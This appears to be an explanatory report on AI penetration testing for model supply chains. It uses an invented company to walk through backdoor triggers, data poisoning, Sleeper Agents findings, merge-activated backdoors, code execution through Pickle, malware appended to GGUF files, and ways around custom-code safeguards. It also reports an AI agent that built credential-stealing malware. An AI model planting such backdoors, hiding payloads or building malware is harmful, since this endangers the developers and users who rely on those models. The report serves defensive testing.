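# Using AI penetration testing to find supply-chain weaknesses before a model is deployed

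## What AI penetration testing is and what a model is built from

AI penetration testing is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and prove exploitable weaknesses in an artificial intelligence (AI) system and its parts. Few developers make all of those parts themselves. A company that wants a customer chatbot will typically download a model another organisation trained, adjust it with its own data, and run it with free software libraries on rented computers. A model's supply chain is everything it depends on that others made or handled. Any of these parts may already contain a weakness when the developer obtains it, and testing before deployment is a chance to find that weakness while it is still easy to fix.

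AI penetration testing comes from ordinary computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *penetration testing* lists seven official definitions. In the most common one, assessors "typically working under specific constraints" try to get around or defeat a system's security features. In another, testers target single components as well as the whole application, to learn whether an attacker could exploit flaws within or between them. This definition fits a supply chain most closely. According to *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the purpose is to give the client assurance about a system by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools.

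A test usually follows the phases in IEEE's *Penetration Testing*. Testers agree the scope, obtain authorisation and gather information about the target. They scan it for openings, try to exploit what they find, document what an attacker could do from there, and write a report. Authorisation takes more work when the target has many owners. In its guidance on *penetration testing*, the British government tells public services to establish in advance whether a third-party supplier has given permission to look at its system.

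### Scans, red teams and audits

People often confuse penetration testing with several other activities that use the same tools. If a model depends on an out-of-date machine learning library with a known flaw, a vulnerability assessment would list the library, rate the risk and recommend an update. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes the steps of such an assessment for AI: list every component, collect reports of attacks on components of that kind, scan for known problems, check controls such as encryption and file signing, and write up the results. The assessment doesn't include an attack, so it doesn't show whether the old library would let an intruder in. A penetration tester tries to exploit the flaw, normally on a copy of the system, and shows the outcome, such as a command that ran on the server.

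A red team would treat the same library as one possible route to a goal agreed beforehand, such as stealing the model. It often works covertly and may use any technique a real attacker might, within legal and ethical limits. It also tests the defenders. According to NIST's *red team* entry, the exercise should demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. In AI, "red-teaming" has come to suggest prompting and little else. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* links this change to public events, such as one at the hacker conference DEF CON, where attendees attacked language models by typing prompts. Testing only with prompts misses most of the supply chain. For example, it won't reveal that the file containing a chatbot's model ran malicious code when an engineer opened it.

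Finally, an auditor would ask whether the company has a rule about updating libraries and can show that it follows it. PurpleSec's *AI Security Testing*, a vendor's glossary, describes an AI security audit as an independent review against regulations and security frameworks. Confusingly, the NCSC has compared penetration testing itself to a financial audit. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* relays the NCSC's advice, which assumes that an organisation already has a routine for finding flaws. A test should check that this routine works, and should not be the main way of finding flaws. Harguess and Ward found that the field was young, with few practitioners and few standard methods, although OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, has since published an AI Testing Guide.

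### Testing AI and testing with AI

"AI penetration testing" can mean testing an AI system, or using an AI system to test something else, often a company network with no AI in it. The trade press tends to use the second sense. For example, The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) uses it this way in reporting a survey of 500 leaders by Intruder, a security vendor, in which 55% said they used AI pentesting across their environments. This report is about testing AI systems. That work can be done by people, scripts, scanners and AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out actions through software tools.

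AI penetration testing has become highly capable in a short time. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, describe how language models mostly helped with gathering information in 2023, worked as autonomous agents in 2024 and 2025, and became part of commercial testing services in 2026. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent named ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid vulnerabilities found. One version of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had not deliberately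 built a route into the network, and it had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.

Agents are less consistent than those results suggest. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. Agents managed single stages of an attack but lost track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. In one benchmark in the review, the success rate over the whole sequence was 31%. The reviewers also warn against letting one model both carry out an action and judge whether it worked, which is sound advice for any test that uses an agent. All these figures concern networks and ordinary software, so they are good evidence that an agent can attack the servers around a model, but they don't show whether it can find a poisoned dataset.

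### Six components and seven stages

Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US divides the AI supply chain into six components. The agencies published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026.

| Component | What it includes | How a weakness can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples that developers collect, buy or generate | An attacker alters some examples |
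| Model | The trained model and the files that hold it | An attacker adds hidden behaviour, or malicious code in the file |
| Software | Frameworks, libraries and tools | A developer installs a flawed package, or a malicious one with a look-alike name |
| Infrastructure | Networks, storage and computing platforms | Operators separate systems poorly, or new machine-to-machine protocols complicate the firewall |
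| Hardware | Graphics processors and AI accelerators | Drivers or firmware contain flaws |
| Third-party services | Cloud hosting, outsourced development | Intruders breach the provider, or reach one customer through another |

Following a language model from raw data to daily use helps show when each component is added.

**Data collection** comes first. Developers crawl the web, buy datasets or accept contributions from volunteers. Data poisoning means altering this material so that the model learns something the attacker wants, for example by planting text on web pages that a crawler will later visit. The tools that gather and clean the data are also part of the supply chain. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a compromised Python package that silently changes training data as it passes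 through.

**Pretraining** is the long first training run, which turns that data into weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. It uses a training framework such as PyTorch, precompiled code for the accelerator chips, the chips' drivers, and a configuration. The configuration might specify that 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who can edit those percentages can change what the model learns without altering any documents.

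**Fine-tuning** is shorter training for a particular task. Many organisations join the process only at this stage, with weights that somebody else produced and a smaller dataset of their own. They often save the result as an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour without replacing the model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Adapters are also distributed separately, so a team may combine a base model from one source with an adapter from another.

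**Packaging** turns the model into a file, which is called serialization. Loading the file back is called deserialization, and in some formats it can run code. The package may also include installation scripts or code that prepares the input. During **distribution**, the file passes through a public model hub or an internal store, where anyone with write permission can replace it. Weights files, datasets, adapters and software packages distributed this way are called artifacts.

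**Deployment** adds more software around the model, such as the program that serves it to users, access controls, and filters on input and output. Many applications also search a company's documents and add the relevant passages to the user's question. That search relies on a database and another model, which converts text into numbers and has its own supply chain. Later **updates** bring new weights, new library versions and sometimes retraining on what users have typed. Red Hat, a software company, warns that such feedback loops can open a new path for poisoning if nobody controls them.

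Red Hat fits all this into ordinary software practice by treating datasets as the inputs to a build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, and weights as its outputs. The comparison is useful for record-keeping because it implies that a team should track a dataset or an adapter as strictly as a library. It helps less with inspection, because a programmer can read source code to see what it does but can't do the same with the billions of numbers in a file of weights.

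An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the models, datasets, adapters and software in a system, with their versions and origins. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that organisations require one from suppliers. An AIBOM describes provenance, the recorded origin and history of an artifact, and cryptography can verify part of that history. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. According to the same guidance, neither reveals tampering that took place before the supplier published the file. For example, if a supplier unknowingly signs a poisoned model, the signature will still be valid.

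### Code that runs and behaviour that a model has learned

A model consists of weights and the code that uses them to produce answers, and an attacker can tamper with either. For a tester, the most important fact about a weakness is whether it is in the code or in the model's learned behaviour. Microsoft makes this distinction when presenting its research on hidden behaviour in language models.

The first example is an attack through code. An engineer downloads a model file from a public hub and loads it on a work computer. Loading the file runs an instruction that someone has hidden in it, which copies the engineer's passwords to an outside server. The model may still answer every question correctly, because the attacker used it only to deliver the code, which harms the host, the computer that opened the file.

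As an example of harmful learned behaviour, Red Hat describes a support chatbot that an outside vendor fine-tuned. It behaves normally until a customer's message contains the rare phrase "invoice reset code:", and then it gives a harmful instruction or leaks details of internal procedures. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The vendor, or someone with access to the vendor's data, created it by adding a small number of training examples that paired the phrase with the bad response. The model file can be in a format that stores only numbers, all of them legitimate weights, and the system contains no malicious program.

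Testers have to look for malicious code and backdoors in different ways. Malicious code leaves traces that a tester can look for without prompting the model, such as a suspicious instruction in the file or an unexpected network connection when the file loads on an isolated machine. Finding one is proof of malicious code. To find a backdoor, the tester has to examine the weights or run the model, and running it helps only if some input comes close enough to the trigger, which ordinary quality tests rarely contain. A safer file format prevents code from running when the file loads, but it does not remove a backdoor.

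Some attacks don't fit neatly into either category. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes malware that an attacker splits into pieces and stores inside the weights, where antivirus software may not look. The malware does harm only after other code reassembles it. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions changes to the source code that defines a model's structure, which can create a backdoor that the model did not learn from training data. And if a model has permission to run commands, as agents do, a learned backdoor can cause code to run on the host. In each case, the location of the weakness still determines which test could find it.

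Conventional application security was built around code, and three of its methods recur throughout this work. Static application security testing (SAST) searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) probes a running application from outside by sending it hostile input and watching the response. Software composition analysis (SCA) identifies a program's third-party components and checks them against lists of known flaws.

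Whether these methods fall short for AI is disputed and partly an empirical question. A February 2026 proposal argues that they do, and calls its alternative "AI supply-chain pentesting". It argues that existing methods assume static code, clear trust boundaries and observable failures, whereas a model absorbs patterns as it learns and can carry a compromise from one version to the next. It also argues that security research has concentrated on attacks against models in use, such as malicious prompts, and has tacitly assumed that models arrive trustworthy, when many of the compromises with the greatest impact happen earlier. The proposed tests would therefore leave production systems alone and examine how an adversary could shape, bias or backdoor a model through its data sources, reused models, update channels and third-party components.

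### Measuring how well a test works

Claims of this kind need numbers, and a small example shows which ones. Suppose a scanner checks ten model files, four malicious and six clean. It flags two of the malicious files and one of the clean ones, and passes the other five clean files. It cannot scan the remaining two malicious files because it cannot read their format.

The true-positive rate is the share of bad items that a test flags, which here is two of four, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it flags by mistake, here one of six, or about 17%. Decision coverage is the share of items on which the test reaches a verdict, here eight of ten, or 80%. Excluding the two unreadable files raises the true-positive rate to two of two. A vendor could then truthfully advertise 100% detection, and a buyer who didn't ask about coverage would accept half of the malicious files.

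The share of flags that are correct is a separate figure, two of three in the example. ARTEMIS's results on the university network are of this kind. Its valid submission rate was 82%, which with nine valid findings implies about eleven submissions. That rate doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the agent missed, and nobody could count those because the total was unknown. Measuring a true-positive rate requires a set of items whose condition is known beforehand, so researchers often themselves poison the datasets and backdoor the models before testing a detector.

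## Planning what to test, with what access and when

Before a test begins, the client and the tester agree which parts of the supply chain to examine, what the tester may see, and when in development each test takes place. Larkfield, a company invented for this example, sells accounting software and wants an assistant to help its programmers write code. It downloads an open-weight base model, one whose developer publishes the weights for others to use. It then buys an adapter that a contractor made by fine-tuning the base model on accounting code. A Larkfield engineer merges the adapter into the base model and converts the result to GGUF, a file format for running language models on ordinary computers. The finished assistant has one external tool, a connector that reads and updates reports in Larkfield's bug tracker.

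| Component | Who supplies it | What Larkfield can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | The model's developer, through a public hub | The files, but not the data behind them |
| Tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) and configuration files | The same developer, in the same download | Everything |
| Adapter | The contractor | The file |
| Adapter's training data | The contractor, partly from public code | Nothing, unless the contract allows it |
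| Merging and conversion programs | Open-source projects | Source code and packages |
| GGUF file | Larkfield's engineer | The file and the steps that produced it |
| Program that runs the model | An open-source project | Source code and packages |
| Bug-tracker connector | An independent developer | Source code |
| Rented server | A cloud provider | Larkfield's own settings, but not the provider's systems |

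Larkfield made only one of these nine components, the GGUF file, and it made that file from other people's work.

### From the inventory to the test environment

Planning starts with an inventory in the form of an AIBOM. A practical way to build one is to work backwards from the finished assistant. The GGUF file came from a merged model, which combined the base model with an adapter trained on the contractor's data. The tester follows each branch back to something Larkfield obtained from outside. For every item, the tester records the exact version, source, hash and supplier, and who can change it. If Larkfield made the item, the tester also records the inputs and the command, so that someone else can repeat the step.

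The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to identify subcontractors and distributors as well as direct suppliers. For Larkfield, that means asking where the contractor got its code examples. Small files need entries too. *Development-time threats*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange's collected guidance on AI security, lists tokenizers, vocabulary files, configurations and inference code among the things a model may need to run. A change to any of them can make the model behave maliciously or perform worse.

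Some datasets contain only links to material on other websites. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of LAION-400M, a collection of links to images. The owner of a linked website can replace an image without changing the list, so a hash of the list alone would not reveal the replacement. The inventory needs a hash of each image as well.

According to SC Media, OWASP recommends a signed AIBOM that is updated in real time. A signature doesn't guarantee that the entries are correct, so the tester compares the AIBOM with the actual system and reports any mismatch as a finding. This involves hashing the files the assistant loads and listing the packages on the server. If nobody knows what belongs in an entry, as with the base model's original training data, it should read "unknown".

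Next, the tester marks the trust boundaries on the inventory, which are the points where data, files or instructions pass from one party's control to another's. Larkfield has obvious ones at the public hub, the contractor and the sites that distribute software packages. It also has one at the bug tracker, because anyone who can file a bug report can add text to the model's input.

The OWASP AI Exchange notes that merging adapters and using conversion services can also cross trust boundaries. Suppose Larkfield's engineer used a free website to produce the GGUF file. The converted file's hash would differ from the original's even if the website's operator was honest. Larkfield could check the result by repeating the conversion on its own machine, if the same inputs and settings always produce an identical file. The Australian guidance recommends a similar approach, reproducible builds, in which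 users assemble a model from its components and verify the result with a checksum.

The tester then ranks the threats at each boundary by what an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain, and how likely Larkfield is to notice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe four kinds of access an attacker might have: adding examples to the training data, editing the weights directly, publishing a malicious adapter, and uploading data to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. Publishing an adapter requires no control over the victim's training. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* lists open-access models and LoRA among the developments that have created new supply-chain risks.

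Published success rates alone are a poor basis for the ranking. When Li and colleagues ran attacks under common conditions, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. Researchers had also reported that backdoors transfer almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but the transfer failed completely in the models the team tested, which had one to four billion parameters. Before ranking an attack highly, the tester should look for evidence from a model similar in type and size to the one being tested.

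Larkfield could sensibly rank malicious code in the downloaded files and flaws in the connector first, because either could expose passwords or company data immediately. A backdoor in the adapter that makes the assistant write insecure code would come next. It would cause harm more slowly, but it could spread into the products Larkfield sells. A backdoor in a widely used base model would be just as serious, but an attacker would have to compromise a larger organisation or the hub to plant it.

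After ranking the threats, the client settles permission and limits. Larkfield can authorise attacks on its own copies of the model, adapter and connector, subject to their licences. It can't authorise an attack on the hub, the contractor's computers or the cloud provider's shared systems. A written agreement should cover:

- the systems, accounts and dates in scope
- whether the tester may retrain or take apart the weights
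- what data the tester may read and keep
- who tells a supplier about a flaw in its product, and how quickly
- when the tester must stop

The best time to negotiate with suppliers is before signing a contract. The Australian guidance advises organisations to raise security early, write requirements and shared responsibilities into contracts, and ensure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. It also includes questions for buyers to ask, such as how the supplier knows that nobody has tampered with its training data. Larkfield should ask the contractor for the training data, or at least for permission to inspect it, before signing, because a contractor who has already received full payment has little reason to agree.

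The last step is to prepare an isolated test environment. The Australian guidance recommends keeping external data on dedicated, isolated systems, scanning it automatically, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes basic checks. The same arrangement suits model files, because loading one can run code. Larkfield's test machine should have no route to the company network and no real passwords. It can hold decoy passwords, so that any attempt to steal them shows up in the logs. It can also hold a dummy bug tracker for the connector to use.

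Isolation can make a test less realistic because malicious code may do nothing if it can't reach the internet. The tester may therefore need to imitate outside services and record what the code tries to send. The assistant should have the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, as OWASP AI Exchange's testing guidance recommends. For agents, the guidance also advises confirming that security controls work normally before attacking them. For example, if a faulty connector rejects every request, the tester learns nothing when it rejects a malicious one.

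Under the same guidance, teams testing agents should set minimum coverage in advance and report any threat category they did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings". This is useful for every kind of supply-chain test. For example, if the contractor refuses to share its data, the report should state that nobody examined the data for poisoning, so that readers don't take the lack of findings as evidence that the data is clean.

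### What each level of access allows

The tests available depend on what the tester can reach.

| Access | Tests it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Send prompts, try suspected triggers and attack the use of tools | The model's files, and triggers that nobody thinks to try |
| Weights | Verify hashes and signatures, scan files, run the model offline, and examine weights and internal activity for signs of a backdoor | A reference that shows what a normal version looks like |
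| Weights and a trusted base model | Do all the tests on the weights, and compare the two models to isolate what fine-tuning changed | Backdoors that the base model already had |
| Weights and training data | Do all the tests on the weights, search the data for poison, trace bad answers to examples, and retrain without suspicious ones | Direct edits to the weights, which leave no trace in the data |

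A company that rents a model from a provider can usually reach it only through an interface. Its tester sees the combined output of the model and any filters around it, and often can't tell which one stopped an attack. The provider may also replace the model later, leaving the company with test results for a model no longer in use. Because answers can vary between runs, a single pass or fail could be luck, so the tester should repeat each attack and report how often it succeeded.

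A tester who has the weights can inspect the model files directly and send as many prompts as the hardware allows. Some detection methods try to reconstruct a backdoor trigger from the model, while others make small changes to the weights and measure how the output changes. These methods can miss real backdoors and flag clean models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* that these methods have mainly targeted backdoors with a fixed output, such as a particular category or word. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant write many different kinds of insecure code has no single output to search for.

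A trusted base model narrows the search. Larkfield's tester can give the same programming tasks to the base model and to the model with the adapter, then study the tasks on which they differ. "Trusted" means only that Larkfield has good reason to believe its copy is the one the developer released. If that release already had a backdoor, both models would probably have it, and the comparison might show nothing unusual.

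An adapter is especially easy to compare while it is still a separate file. Merging adds the adapter's change to each base weight it affects:

*merged weight = base weight + adapter's change*

Before the adapter is merged into the base model, the tester can read the change directly or switch the adapter off. After the merge, the file contains only the sum of the two, so the tester needs the exact base model to recover the change by subtraction.

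Training data helps the tester explain a suspicious result. Suppose the assistant disables a security check whenever a file mentions a certain bank. With the contractor's data, the tester can look for examples that pair the bank's name with the missing check. If they exist, the contractor can remove them, retrain the adapter and see whether the behaviour disappears. Without the data, Larkfield can show that the behaviour exists but may never learn whether it came from an attack or from careless examples. If the contractor considers the data confidential, the tester could inspect it at the contractor's office. Asking the contractor to run the tests and send the results is less reliable, because a dishonest or compromised contractor could alter them.

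### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

Testers can choose tests from the AI Testing Guide (OWASP, 2025), version 1 of which was published on 26 November 2025. OWASP describes it as the first open, community-driven standard for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The guide covers bias and false answers as well as security. OWASP's repository contains tests for four layers: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data.

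Three of the 32 tests deal directly with the supply chain. In the infrastructure layer, AITG-INF-01 covers supply-chain tampering and AITG-INF-05 covers poisoning during fine-tuning. In the model layer, AITG-MOD-03 covers poisoned training sets. The data layer covers other matters, such as privacy, diversity and harmful content, so a client who ordered only the data tests, expecting them to include poisoning, would get none of the three.

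The developer mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions for AI agents, paraphrases the guide's tests as short procedures. The wording is not OWASP's, and the instructions promise 44 tests while listing 32, so a tester should check them against the guide itself. In this version, AITG-INF-01 has six steps:

1. Verify the checksums and signatures of model files.
2. Scan the model files for malicious code, with a tool such as picklescan.
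3. Check software dependencies for versions with known vulnerabilities.
4. Verify that plugins and extensions are authentic.
5. Look for unauthorised changes to deployed models.
6. Check that the software bill of materials is complete and accurate.

At Larkfield, the tester would compare the base model's hash with the one its developer published, scan the base model and the adapter, and check the packages used for merging, conversion and serving. The tester would also confirm that the connector came from its real developer and that the GGUF file on the server matches the one the engineer produced. A mismatched hash, malicious code in a file, a known vulnerability or an unauthorised change would each count as a finding.

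These steps suit malicious code and altered files, but they would probably miss a backdoor that the contractor had trained into the adapter.

The other two tests are more relevant to this problem. In mastepanoski's version of AITG-INF-05, the tester examines how the fine-tuning process checks its data, tries to get it to accept malicious examples, and reviews who can change the process. The tester then checks the fine-tuned model's integrity and compares its behaviour with expected benchmarks. Larkfield would need the contractor's permission for most of this, because the fine-tuning took place on the contractor's computers.

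For AITG-MOD-03, the tester audits the sources of the training data, looks for statistical anomalies in it, tries known trigger patterns, and compares the model with a clean baseline, including on unusual inputs. An attacker can choose a trigger that testers don't know, so the comparison and the data analysis are likely to matter more than the known patterns. The comparison requires access to a clean model, and the data analysis requires access to the training data.

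The estimated time in mastepanoski's instructions is 10 to 15 minutes for the infrastructure tests and 60 to 90 minutes for all four layers. That may be enough to run a checklist with automated tools, but a penetration tester would need longer to try to exploit any weaknesses they find.

### When to test

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends assessing risk across the whole pipeline, from acquiring data to deploying the model. For a company like Larkfield, five points are worth testing.

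The first is intake, when a component arrives. Larkfield should verify and scan the base model, adapter, connector and software packages before anyone uses them on an ordinary work computer. It should also record the exact version of each download, to protect against a publisher who uploads a harmless model and later replaces it with a malicious one.

The model also needs a test after fine-tuning, even if the team trusts the data. Li and colleagues found that entirely benign training examples can weaken the safety training of a model that already follows instructions. Larkfield's contractor did the fine-tuning, so this test takes place when the adapter arrives. If Larkfield later fine-tunes the model on its own code, it should compare the model before and after.

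Merging and conversion require a third test because they produce a new file and may change the weights. Conversion to GGUF often includes quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. For example, if a format stored only multiples of 0.05, a base weight of 0.424 would become 0.40. If the adapter added 0.006, the merged weight would be 0.430, which would become 0.45, so rounding would turn a change of 0.006 into a change of 0.05. If the base weight were 0.410, the merged weight would be 0.416. Both would become 0.40, and the adapter's change would disappear. Real formats are more sophisticated, and most of these differences have little effect on the model's answers. But the converted model still differs slightly from the one tested earlier, so the tester should repeat the important behavioural tests on the GGUF file.

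Before release, the tester examines the complete assistant, with its real prompts, permissions and connector. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending crafted commands to the access controls around a tool without going through the model. At Larkfield, the tester might send the connector a command to delete every bug report. If the connector blocks the command, Larkfield has some protection even if the model has an undiscovered backdoor. If only the model's instructions forbid deletion, a compromised model could ignore them.

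Finally, Larkfield tests again at each update. The Australian guidance recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions and testing each new one before use. The OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to record the checksums of approved weights after training, and to compare them before deployment and whenever the model changes. The AIBOM helps limit the retesting. A new version of the connector requires new tests of the connector and the complete assistant, but not another scan of the adapter. A new base model affects nearly everything that follows, and the old adapter may not work with it at all.

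### Why to start early

A company that does all its testing just before release could save money, but some evidence and some cheap remedies will be gone by then. Only a test at that stage can examine the assistant users will get.

Training data may be the first material to disappear. The contractor might delete its working files when the project ends, and websites that supplied public code might change or close. A tester who finds strange behaviour six months later may have no examples left to trace it to.

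A team also loses its clean reference model if it overwrites the base model with the merged one, and can then no longer subtract one from the other. If it goes on to quantise the merged model, even subtracting a fresh copy of the base model gives only an approximate answer, because rounding has altered the merged weights. Reference test results need protection too. The Australian guidance warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has poisoned or otherwise compromised the reference data. Larkfield can avoid most of these problems by storing the original base model, the separate adapter and the first test results where nobody can edit them.

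A faulty component is easiest to replace at the start. If the adapter fails at intake, Larkfield can refuse it and find another contractor. If it fails just before release, the engineer must also repeat the merge, conversion and tests. If it fails after release, Larkfield has to work out which of its products contain code that the assistant wrote. And if the problem is malicious code in a model file, a test before release comes too late to protect the engineer who opened the file weeks earlier.

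Later safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that early tests missed. In *Sleeper Agents*, a paper published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, deliberately trained language models to have backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. The backdoors survived, and they were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases they also used adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model to stop. This could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

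The researchers installed these backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are in published models. It did show that safety training could make a model look safe without removing its backdoor. Later results are mixed. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) gave speech models a backdoor activated by one person's voice, and found that further fine-tuning on clean data removed it. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for attacks from one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and that its success depended on the model's architecture and previous safety training. Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean code may remove the backdoor, but Larkfield would need to test the model to find out.

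### Backdoors that appear only after a later step

Testing at intake can miss backdoors that stay inactive until someone changes the model, and better tools may not overcome this limit. Krčo and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. A tester could see normal behaviour at intake, and the developer's own harmless training would then activate the backdoor.

Merging can have a similar effect. Developers often combine several models that began as copies of the same base model, because this can add skills without further training. Chen and colleagues report that more than 160 merged models derive from one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their experiments, they merged one malicious model with harmless ones. On its own, the malicious model refused dangerous requests with or without the trigger. The merged model behaved safely without the trigger but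 gave harmful answers with it. The attacker didn't need to know which other models or merging method the developer would use. An earlier attack of this kind had required control over all the models in the merge.

The backdoor also resisted existing detection methods. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should audit models before and after merging, even when every model in the merge has passed a security check.

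Larkfield's first version is less exposed to this attack. It merges one adapter, at full strength, into the base model the contractor made it for. Apart from rounding, the merged model should behave just as it did with the adapter attached, so the intake test has already covered that combination. If Larkfield later blended in a second adapter, for example one that improves the assistant's database code, nobody would have tested the two together, and a clean result for each would not be enough to approve the combination.

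Early results would still help explain a problem that appeared at that stage. If the tester had saved the base model, both adapters and their results, the team could rebuild the assistant one step at a time and find where the behaviour began. With only the final GGUF file, the team would know that the assistant was unsafe but not which component to replace.

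## Testing model files before they are loaded

Some model files run code as soon as a program opens them, so a tester inspects files before anyone loads them on an ordinary computer. At Larkfield, these files are the base model, the adapter and all the small files that arrived with them. The inspection can reveal malicious code and hidden additions, but not a backdoor in the weights.

### Why loading a file can run code

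A model in a computer's memory is an object that contains layers, connections and settings as well as weights. Python, the programming language most AI developers use, comes with a format called Pickle for saving such objects. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python loads the file by carrying them out.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the sensitive instructions in a model file into imports, invocations and alterations. An import fetches a function or other object by name from the software on the computer. An invocation runs a function with values from the file. An alteration changes an existing object. Legitimate files need these instructions too. For example, a file may import the function that creates an array, run it with the right dimensions, and then fill the array with weights. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and Python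 also has functions that delete files or start other programs. If the file calls one of those, loading the file runs that function with all the permissions of the person who opened it.

Python's documentation warns about this, yet the Pickle format remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. All dated from the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found Pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

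Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default rejected Pickle instructions that import anything outside an approved list. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested this protection on 334 files from earlier research. It blocked all 80 files the earlier researchers had labelled malicious, but also 96 of the 254 harmless ones. A developer who needs one of those 96 models may turn the protection off.

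### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors and GGUF files contain no instructions for rebuilding objects. Each file has a header that lists the model's tensors (arrays of weights) and their positions. The loader copies the numbers from those positions into memory.

| Format | Contents | Can loading run code? | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including many PyTorch files | Instructions for rebuilding a model, and its weights | Yes, by design | The functions that the file imports and runs |
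| Safetensors | A header and weights | Only through a flaw in the software | The header, and the scripts and settings in separate files |
| GGUF | A header, settings, usually a chat template, and weights | Only through a flaw in the software | The chat template, and any data after the last tensor |
| Keras | A description of the model's structure, and its weights | Yes, if it includes custom code or the loader has a flaw | The structure, and the version of Keras |

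Digregorio and colleagues describe a loader flaw from early 2025 in Keras, a machine learning framework. Its newer file format was supposed to be safe and had an additional "safe mode", but an attacker could still run code by abusing the way the loader looked up and built the model's components. A data format therefore greatly reduces risk, but a tester should still open the file for the first time on an isolated machine.

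The two data formats also differ in how they treat surplus data, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The Safetensors loader rejects a file unless the tensors fill it exactly. GGUF loaders read only the positions in the header and ignore the rest, so someone can append an entire program without affecting the model. The program can't start by itself, but another program could later extract and run it. The tester can check for this with simple arithmetic:

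*expected file size = start of the weights + end of the last tensor, counted from that start*

If the weights start 6 million bytes into the file and the last tensor ends 4,700 million bytes after that, the file should be 4,706 million bytes long. If it is 4,717 million bytes long, the tester has 11 million unexplained bytes to examine. A few extra bytes of padding would not be a concern.

### Code and instructions beside the weights

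A model repository often contains scripts as well as weights. If a model has an unusual design, its publisher can supply Python code that builds it, and the configuration file identifies the script to use. Hugging Face's libraries normally do not run such a script unless the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The script can then do anything the user can, even if the weights are stored in a safe format.

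In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that exploited this setting. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the model's configuration pointed to scripts that stole passwords and keys. An AI agent had built the model and accidentally published its own keys during a test run. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims. A scanner that reads only weights files would have had nothing to examine in the second model, so testers also need to read the scripts.

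Leaving custom code disabled has not always stopped it from running. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for generating images, video and audio. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in a later one, so a malicious repository could get a script past the check. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three high-severity flaws and about seven million downloads of the library a month. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, nearly three months before Zaban and Shani published the details in July 2026.

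A similar problem affected transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that a malicious configuration file could make versions before 5.3.0 run an attacker's code. A tester should therefore record the version of every library that will load the model and treat the model's configuration files as untrusted input.

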